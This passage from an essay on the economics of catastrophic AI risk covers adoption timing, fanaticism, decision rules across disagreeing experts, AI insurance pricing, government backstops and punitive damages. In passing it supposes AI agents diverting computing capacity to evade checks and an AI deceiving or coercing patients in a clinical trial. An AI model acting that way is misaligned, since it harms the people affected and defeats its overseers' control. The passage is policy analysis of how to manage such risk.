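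In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a faster-growing technology can call for slower adoption. Damage is proportional to how powerful the technology is, so faster growth makes a permanent mistake worse. Faster growth also makes the distant future count for more, so a short delay loses relatively little. The model assumes damage of one to five times a sector's output and a 50% chance of getting stuck with the technology. If the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, 29% of sectors should have switched after 30 years and all of them after a little over 40. If it grows by 3.8%, 14% should have switched after 30 years and all of them after almost 60.

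They set the starting probability of a disaster at 20%, twice the median from a survey of AI researchers, because they wanted to include disasters short of extinction. The doubling is a guess, but it affects the model's result less than it would affect an expected loss, as their formula shows for the slower growth rate.

| Starting probability of a disaster | Years until every sector should have switched |
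|---|---|
| 20% | 43 |
| 10% | 32 |
| 2% | 14 |
| 0.12% | Under 2 |

If two estimates of the probability differ tenfold, the expected losses also differ tenfold, but the timetables differ only threefold. The two camps' medians in the adversarial collaboration, 20% and 0.12%, still lead to timetables of two generations and two years, respectively.

The model's account of how people learn fits misalignment poorly. In the model, a disaster arrives at the same rate however many sectors have switched, so society can learn about the risk by waiting and watching. If only widely used or far more capable systems can cause the disaster, society will learn very little from years of caution with weak systems, and the formula will be falsely reassuring. Acemoglu and Lensman mention that adoption might itself raise the risk or speed up learning, but leave both possibilities for later work.

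They also find that private firms adopt too quickly because they ignore the damage that falls on others. A tax equal to the expected value of that damage would correct this, if regulators knew the damage in each sector. Carpenter and colleagues ask how anyone would estimate the damage, and whether policymakers would do so before a disaster. No model published in 2026 seems to use a full loss distribution from human experts.

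The nearest is Pinter's model, whose parameters come from language models. When every firm in it pays for more checks on its AI agents, wages rise, the agents' useful work becomes less profitable and the agents have more reason to divert computing capacity, which undoes part of the benefit. Moving a little money from AI capacity to checks can make people better off in the model, but spending more on checks alone doesn't necessarily do so. An expert who estimates the slope that the spending rule requires from a safeguard's effect at one company may therefore overstate the effect across an economy.

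### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

Under the expected-value rule, a large enough loss can justify heavy spending to reduce its probability by a tiny amount. If an analyst values extinction at $1 sextillion, the figure reached earlier by counting a million years of future births without discounting, a $1 billion programme pays for itself if it lowers the probability of extinction by one in a trillion. Nobody could confirm or refute an estimate that small. Anyone who can describe a large enough loss could claim the whole budget, ahead of programmes that would certainly save thousands of lives. Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for preferring a tiny chance of an enormous benefit to a certain and substantial one, and many take the conclusion as proof that something is wrong with the rule.

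Beckstead and Thomas (2024) argue in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* that rejecting fanaticism also has drawbacks. Suppose a programme is certain to save a million lives, and can be swapped repeatedly for one that would save ten times as many lives with 99% of the previous chance of success. Each swap looks like a good deal, but after 2,000 of them the chance of saving anyone is about 1 in 500 million.

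There are three possible responses, all of which Beckstead and Thomas regard as unpalatable. We can accept the final gamble, which they call reckless. We can refuse one of the swaps, which they call timid, and which means that at some point we turn down a slightly smaller chance of a gain no matter how large the gain is. Or we can say that each option is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first, in which case we can't use "better" to rank a long list of options.

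*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) goes further and concludes that fanaticism is the least bad choice. Wilkinson argues that avoiding it can make our decisions depend on events that nobody can affect. A common way to avoid fanaticism is to put a ceiling on total value, so that additional good counts for less as the total approaches the ceiling. But then the value of saving lives today, and therefore the right AI safety budget, depends on how much good the world already contains, including how well people lived in ancient Egypt. Wilkinson also shows that people who reject fanaticism must sometimes prefer one option to another while knowing that they would reverse that preference if they learned more, whatever they learned.

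I find no easy answer to these arguments in the AI literature, but most decisions about AI don't need one, because the probabilities experts report are not tiny. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 0.08% chance to a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2030, even with slow AI progress. The lowest forecasts for 2030 in the earlier projects were about 0.01%. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon, an early advocate of ignoring small probabilities, set his threshold at that same level, 1 in 10,000. Governments routinely regulate pollution and road safety to remove risks to individuals that are smaller than that.

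The difference that one programme makes can be tiny. With the effectiveness in Jones's baseline, $1 billion of American spending lowers the risk of extinction by about 1 in 9 million. This still isn't the kind of gamble philosophers worry about, because it is a small share of a large effort. A thousand such programmes would lower the risk by about 1 in 9,000. Rejecting each one because its own contribution is too small to matter would mean rejecting the whole effort, just as nobody would vote if everyone ignored small chances of swinging an election.

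The objection does apply when the case for prevention rests entirely on the size of the future. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, point out that an argument from future generations would justify reducing existential risk even if it took extreme sacrifices from people alive now, so democratic governments can't use it to set policy. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes. An analyst can check which argument a budget rests on by valuing only the people alive today. At $80 quadrillion for eight billion lives, a $1 billion programme has to lower the risk of extinction by 1 in 80 million to justify its cost. If it passes only when the analyst also counts a million years of births, the case for it depends on Wilkinson being right.

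## Decision rules, insurance and liability when the average is unreliable

In an invented example, a government is choosing between three policies for advanced AI. It could add no new measures, spend $50 billion on outside testing that halves the risk of disaster, or accept a $1 trillion cost for a pause that removes 90% of the risk. Three experts have estimated how likely two kinds of disaster are if it does nothing.

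| | Optimist | Moderate | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a $1 trillion disaster | 2% | 6% | 10% |
| Chance of a $100 trillion catastrophe | 0.01% | 0.5% | 4% |
| Expected cost with no new measures | $30 billion | $560 billion | $4.10 trillion |
| Expected cost with testing | $65 billion | $330 billion | $2.10 trillion |
| Expected cost with a pause | $1.00 trillion | $1.06 trillion | $1.41 trillion |

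The expected costs include the price of the policy. The expected-value rule favours testing if the experts get equal weight, and the pause if the pessimist gets more than about 55% of the weight. If the pessimist replaced the $100 trillion catastrophe with a power-law tail with an infinite mean, all three policies would have an infinite expected cost and the rule could not rank them.

### Five rules that rely less on the average

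Other rules give different answers. This table shows the figure each rule compares, in trillions of dollars except in the second row. The lowest figure in each row is best.

| What the rule compares | No new measures | Testing | Pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost, equal weights | 1.56 | 0.83 | 1.16 |
| Highest chance of catastrophe from any expert | 4% | 2% | 0.4% |
| 95% value at risk, equal weights | 1.00 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
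| Average of the worst 5%, equal weights | 30.8 | 15.7 | 4.1 |
| Largest regret | 2.69 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Highest expected cost from any expert | 4.10 | 2.10 | 1.41 |

The government could set a limit on the chance of catastrophe. If every expert must put that chance at 1% or lower, only the pause is acceptable. With a limit of 3%, testing is also acceptable and costs far less. With a limit of 0.1%, no policy is acceptable and the rule gives no guidance. The rule doesn't require an estimate of how much a catastrophe would cost beyond the threshold, but somebody has to choose the limit. Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, suggests that policymakers ask what risk they would find unacceptably high.

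The 95% value at risk is the 95% quantile of the loss distribution, so the loss has at most a 5% chance of exceeding it. With no new measures, the experts' average chance of some disaster is 7.5%, but their average chance of the catastrophe is only 1.5%. The 95% value at risk is therefore $1 trillion, the cost of the smaller disaster. It would still be $1 trillion if the catastrophe cost a thousand times more, because value at risk does not depend on the size of losses beyond the quantile.

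Regulators who rely on value at risk can also miss a danger when they look at companies one at a time. Suppose ten developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a $10 trillion loss. Each has a 95% value at risk of zero. Together they have a 9.6% chance of causing at least one such loss, so their combined 95% value at risk is $10 trillion.

The average loss beyond a quantile, often called expected shortfall, avoids both problems. The worst 5% of outcomes includes the catastrophe, so this rule favours the pause. But it doesn't help when the mean is infinite, because

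$$E[L] = 0.95 \times \text{average of the lower 95\%} + 0.05 \times \text{average of the worst 5\%}$$

If the mean loss is infinite, the average of the worst 5% of losses must be infinite too, because the other 95% can't average more than the 95% quantile, which is finite. The lognormal and Pareto curves fitted earlier both have a median of $10 billion and a 95% quantile, or value at risk, of $1 trillion. The average loss beyond that quantile is about $9 trillion for the lognormal and infinite for the Pareto.

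Minimax regret compares each policy with the one that would have been best if a given expert were right. If the optimist is right, a government that chose the pause has spent $973 billion more than it needed to. If the pessimist is right, a government that chose testing is $690 billion worse off than it would have been with the pause. Testing has the smallest worst-case regret, so it is the minimax regret choice.

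Adding another policy can change this result, even if the rule doesn't choose that policy and nobody has learned anything new about AI. Suppose someone proposes a stricter pause that costs $1.05 trillion and removes 99.5% of the risk. If the pessimist is right, this is now the best policy, which raises the largest regret from testing to $1.03 trillion. The largest regret is still $973 billion for the original pause and is $1.02 trillion for the stricter one, so the rule now favours the original pause.

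The last rule is for people who dislike ambiguity, meaning uncertainty about which probability distribution is right. In its most cautious form, they judge each policy by the highest expected cost that any expert gives for it. The most pessimistic expert then determines the decision, and a new panel member who is even more pessimistic could take over that role. A milder form gives a share *a* of the weight to the highest expected cost and the rest to the equal-weight average. In this example, the pause becomes the best choice when *a* exceeds about 32%.

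Both regret and the ambiguity rule start from each expert's mean, so they can't compare policies if the pessimist's mean is infinite under all of them. Value at risk and a limit on the chance of catastrophe still work, but only because neither depends on the size of the worst losses. Whichever rule is used, someone still has to decide how much those losses matter.

### Premiums, capital and limits

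Insurers face a narrower problem because they can refuse to cover part of the loss. Trout and colleagues propose a formula for pricing cover for an AI agent.

$$\text{Premium} = \frac{\text{severity} \times \text{probability} \times \text{exposure} \times \text{system} \times \text{sector} \times \text{accumulation}}{1 - \text{profit margin}}$$

The first three factors give the expected loss. If the average failure costs $200,000, one task in a million fails, and the customer's agents perform 500,000 tasks a year, the expected loss is $100,000. The next three adjust it for the system's design, the customer's industry and the chance that one cause produces claims from many customers. With factors of 1.2, 1.5 and 1.1 and a 10% profit margin, the premium is $220,000.

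There are too few past claims to supply these numbers, and the technology changes faster than claims come in. Trout and colleagues therefore suggest estimating the probability from realistic tests of the customer's own system, and the worst severity from red teaming, in which testers try to make the system fail. The accumulation factor is the most uncertain. They think accumulation risk is low or manageable now but expect that to change quickly.

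An insurer also needs capital to pay claims in a bad year. European rules, for example, require enough to survive all but the worst year in 200, which is a 99.5% value at risk. An insurer that sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1% annual chance of a $1 million claim, expects to pay $100 million a year. If the claims are independent, it needs less than $30 million of extra capital to meet that standard.

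Now suppose that all the customers rely on the same AI model, and a defect with a 1% annual probability would make all of them claim at once. Expected claims are still $100 million, but the insurer needs another $9.9 billion of capital. If investors want an 8% return on that money, the premium rises from about $10,200 to $89,000 per policy. Few customers would pay $89,000 to insure an expected loss of $10,000.

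When losses are heavy-tailed, diversification can fail to reduce an insurer's risk even if claims are independent. When the tail index α is below 1, the largest claim tends to account for most of the total, and the capital needed for *n* policies grows roughly as *n* to the power 1/α. At an index of 0.5, an insurer that doubles its number of policies needs about four times the capital. Trout and colleagues write that new policies then add exposure to catastrophe faster than they add premiums to absorb it.

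A coverage limit solves this problem for the insurer. With the earlier Pareto curve, the average loss from an incident is infinite, but if insurers together pay at most $50 billion per incident, their average payout is about $20 billion. They need to know how likely a loss is to reach the limit, but not how far it might exceed it. Any loss above the limit falls on the developer, the victims or the government.

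Policies written specifically for AI currently cover up to about $50 million, according to Trout and colleagues. Most of insurers' exposure comes from cyber and general liability policies that don't mention AI, so insurers may owe money for risks they never priced. Many have responded by excluding AI losses from those policies.

Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They list six conditions for insurability, including that losses are independent and have a maximum size. They conclude that dependence on a few AI models is the only truly new problem for insurers. Their comparison uses what insurers say publicly, so it can't show which claims they would pay.

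Trout and colleagues recommend excluding failures of the underlying models for now. But without detailed logs, it is often impossible to tell whether the model or the customer's software caused a loss, so both sides could end up arguing in court over whether the exclusion applies.

### Government as insurer of last resort

Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to provide some cover for AI catastrophes below $50 billion and almost none above that. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risk and has an interest in a larger market. Governments tend to pay for part of the largest disasters, since they can't credibly promise to leave victims without help. If they agree in advance to pay, they can ask for something in return, such as fees or safety requirements.

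For decades, the Price-Anderson Act has divided the cost of American nuclear accidents into layers. Private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million, nuclear companies together cover about the next $13 billion, and the government covers the rest. If AI developers had the same arrangement, they and their insurers would pay for two thirds of a $20 billion disaster but only about 0.1% of a $10 trillion one. The arrangement would therefore give developers little reason to worry about the far tail.

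The fees were not a good incentive for safety either. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, points out that the government based each nuclear plant's fee on its maximum power output. Once a plant was built, its operator couldn't lower the fee by running it more safely.

Terrorism insurance is a more recent precedent. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers withdrew cover, and some aircraft and building projects could not meet the insurance conditions of their loans. A federal backstop brought insurers back. Trout and colleagues call it a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard, meaning people take more risk when someone else will pay. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law (2026)* similarly objects that state-backed compensation for AI harm would leave the public with the losses while companies kept the profits.

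In an earlier paper, Trout proposes to reduce this problem by charging a fee for every large training run, based on a regular survey of experts. The experts would estimate the probability of each disaster, and a government agency would estimate its cost. A run with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster would carry a fee of $1 billion. Because developers would pay in advance, the fee could discourage them from risking even disasters that would leave nobody alive to collect compensation.

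Developers would take part in the survey, since they know their systems best, but they have a reason to understate the danger. Trout would ignore a developer's own answer when setting that developer's fee, and would reward honesty with a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an estimate and also predicts what the others will say. An answer earns more if it is more common than the group predicted. If the group expects 10% of its members to say "1 in 1,000" and 20% do, those who said it receive a bonus.

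In theory, experts then do best by being honest, if they expect most of the others to be honest too. But they could all be honest and wrong, especially about the tail. Trout also notes that the method depends on experts not having seen a recent survey of the same people. That condition would be hard to meet, because panels such as LEAP publish results regularly.

### Punitive damages for disasters that have not happened

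Courts can make companies pay for the harm they cause, but not for harm that exceeds everything they own or leaves nobody to sue. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes that courts charge companies for the risk of such harm when a smaller accident reveals it. The company would compensate the victims and pay punitive damages for the catastrophe it might have caused.

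In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial and deceives or coerces patients into taking part. Some fall ill and sue. He supposes that the developer had taken a 1 in 500 chance of a $1 trillion disaster, which is an expected harm of $2 billion. He suggests that each patient receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of $100,000 in compensation, which implies 100 patients.

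Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages to Mitigate Catastrophic AI Risk* gives the general formula for one plaintiff's share,

$$S = N \times \frac{C_P}{C_T} \times \frac{E_P}{E_A}$$

*N* is the expected harm too large for anyone to compensate, *C*ₚ is the plaintiff's ordinary compensation, and *C*ₜ is the total expected harm that courts can compensate. The last fraction measures how closely the injury is connected to the catastrophic risk. If precautions against this injury would reduce that risk only a fifth as much as precautions against the average injury, the plaintiff receives a fifth of the usual share. A company can't lower *N* by preventing minor accidents if the larger danger remains.

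To calculate *N*, a court needs the upper part of a loss distribution. If *T* is the largest loss that a company can insure or pay,

$$N = T \times P(L > T) + \int_T^\infty P(L > x)\,dx$$

In the 2024 AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil said that insurance policies tend to top out around $10 billion, while his paper used $1 trillion for the limit, *T*. The choice may not matter much. If a system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $100 billion loss and a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion loss, *N* is $1.1 billion with the lower limit and $1 billion with the higher one, so the probability of the largest loss matters far more than the choice of limit.

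No survey so far provides that probability in a usable form. The surveys cover AI in general, whereas a court would need to know what the developer should have believed about one system before releasing it. Weil suggests using tests of the system's abilities and tendencies, and letting juries hear from opposing experts. He doesn't expect juries to be precise, but argues that as long as their awards aren't biased in one direction, developers will expect to pay about the right amount.

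Trout objects that such estimates would be ad hoc and highly variable, and that developers might gain more by investing in good lawyers than in safety. This is the most serious difficulty with using elicited losses in court, because nobody can check whether the errors cancel out. Suppose one side's expert puts the chance of a $10 trillion loss at 1 in 10,000 and the other side's expert puts it at 1 in a million. A jury that settles on 1 in 100,000 would award $100 million. But if the two experts are equally likely to be right, the expected harm is $505 million.

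The developer may also expect to pay too little because many dangerous systems will never lead to a lawsuit. If only one in ten systems like the one in Weil's example harms patients first, a $2 billion award gives each developer an expected bill of $200 million. Weil's formula corrects for this if *C*ₜ is the harm expected before release, because the total award then rises to $20 billion. But he also says that estimating *C*ₜ means finding out how much harm the system has done, and defining it that way removes the correction.

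Some risks may give no warning, and Weil concedes in a post for the Institute for Law & AI that his approach has trouble with them. American law is another obstacle, because courts require malice or recklessness for punitive damages and are reluctant to award large multiples of ordinary compensation, such as the multiple of 200 in Weil's example.

An award can also be too large to collect. If eight billion lives are valued at $80 quadrillion, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is an expected loss of $80 billion. If the court also counts a million years of future births, the expected loss rises to $1 quadrillion. Weil would require developers to carry more liability insurance as their systems become more dangerous, according to a talk notice from Harvard College (2026), but no insurer could cover an award of $1 quadrillion.

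### Whether governments should use these probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of extinction risk from AI. They reason that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, and that nobody can explain where these estimates come from. They don't object to making the estimates as research.

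They consider three possible sources for an estimate of the risk: past cases, theory and personal judgement. There are no past AI takeovers to extrapolate from, and no theory comparable to the physics astronomers use to estimate the risk from large asteroids. That leaves personal judgement, which varies enormously. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a quarter of AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of superforecasters gave answers too close to zero to see on the chart.

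Track records can't show who is right, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who is identical but never gives a probability below 1%. If the two answered different questions, identifying the better one would take about a hundred million forecasts with a common scoring rule and about a trillion with the Brier score. By a rough calculation, about 100,000 would be enough with the first rule if both answered the same questions. That is still far more than any panel could answer, so their conclusion holds.

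They prefer policies that suit a range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. They oppose restricting AI development because they think restrictions would probably increase the risk of extinction.

Hickman, who worked for Metaculus when she replied, points out that these are also claims about probability. She asks how much restrictions would increase the risk, if they would increase it at all, and what range of estimates a policy should suit. Speakers who give a number at least make clear what they mean by "negligible".

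One of her own examples unintentionally supports this point. She imagines someone who puts the risk of extinction at one in a million, gives a 1% chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid, and would raise the risk to one in a thousand after such an attack. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk already makes the overall risk at least one in 100,000. Nobody could have found the mistake if she had written "tiny", "unlikely" and "small" instead of giving numbers.

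A government that refuses to state a probability still acts as if it had one. Suppose it turns down the $50 billion testing programme in the example above, and cares only about preventing the $100 trillion catastrophe. The programme would halve the risk, which is worth the money if the probability is above 0.1%, so turning it down makes sense only if the probability is lower. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that those who want to restrict freedom carry the burden of proof. That is a good reply to a proposed ban, but a weaker one to a publicly funded testing programme.

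In a comment on the essay at AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander argues that if nobody knows whether the risk is high or low, policies should also be helpful if it is high. In the example, testing costs $35 billion more than it saves if the optimist is right. If it also prevented $40 billion of ordinary software failures, it would be better than doing nothing whichever expert was right. But whether the government should go further and choose the pause would still depend on how much it trusts the pessimist.

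Narayanan and Kapoor make a strong case against treating a survey's average probability of extinction as a fact. Their case is much weaker when a government uses a published range of estimates, with the reasons behind them, to find out which decisions depend on the disputed numbers.

### What a usable report should contain

Different users need different parts of the loss distribution, and a single expected loss serves few of them.

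| User | What they need |
|---|---|
| Insurer selling $50 million policies | Frequency and size of losses up to the limit, and how often customers would claim together |
| Insurance regulator | The 99.5% quantile for the whole market |
| Government offering a backstop | The probability of losses above $50 billion, and their average size |
| Court setting punitive damages | The expected uninsurable harm from one system, as estimated before its release |
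| Legislature choosing a policy | Each expert's distribution with and without the policy, and the policy's cost |

A report can serve most of these users if it includes the following.

- The exact question, the background material and the date on which the experts answered. A probability from before a major incident may be out of date a month later.
- How the organisers chose the experts, how many refused or gave no number, and who has a financial interest in the answer.
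- Each expert's answers and reasons, without names if necessary. Narayanan and Kapoor also want forecasters to explain their process and evidence, so that policymakers can judge whether the justification is good enough.
- Deaths, financial losses and permanent loss of control on separate lines, before any conversion into dollars.
- The share of the expected loss that comes from beyond the last point the experts estimated.
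- The expected loss under at least two curves and two pooling rules, with any cap on losses stated next to the result.
- The point at which a decision would change, such as the 55% weight on the pessimist in the example.
- What each expert would need to see to change their estimate substantially, so that readers know when to ask again.
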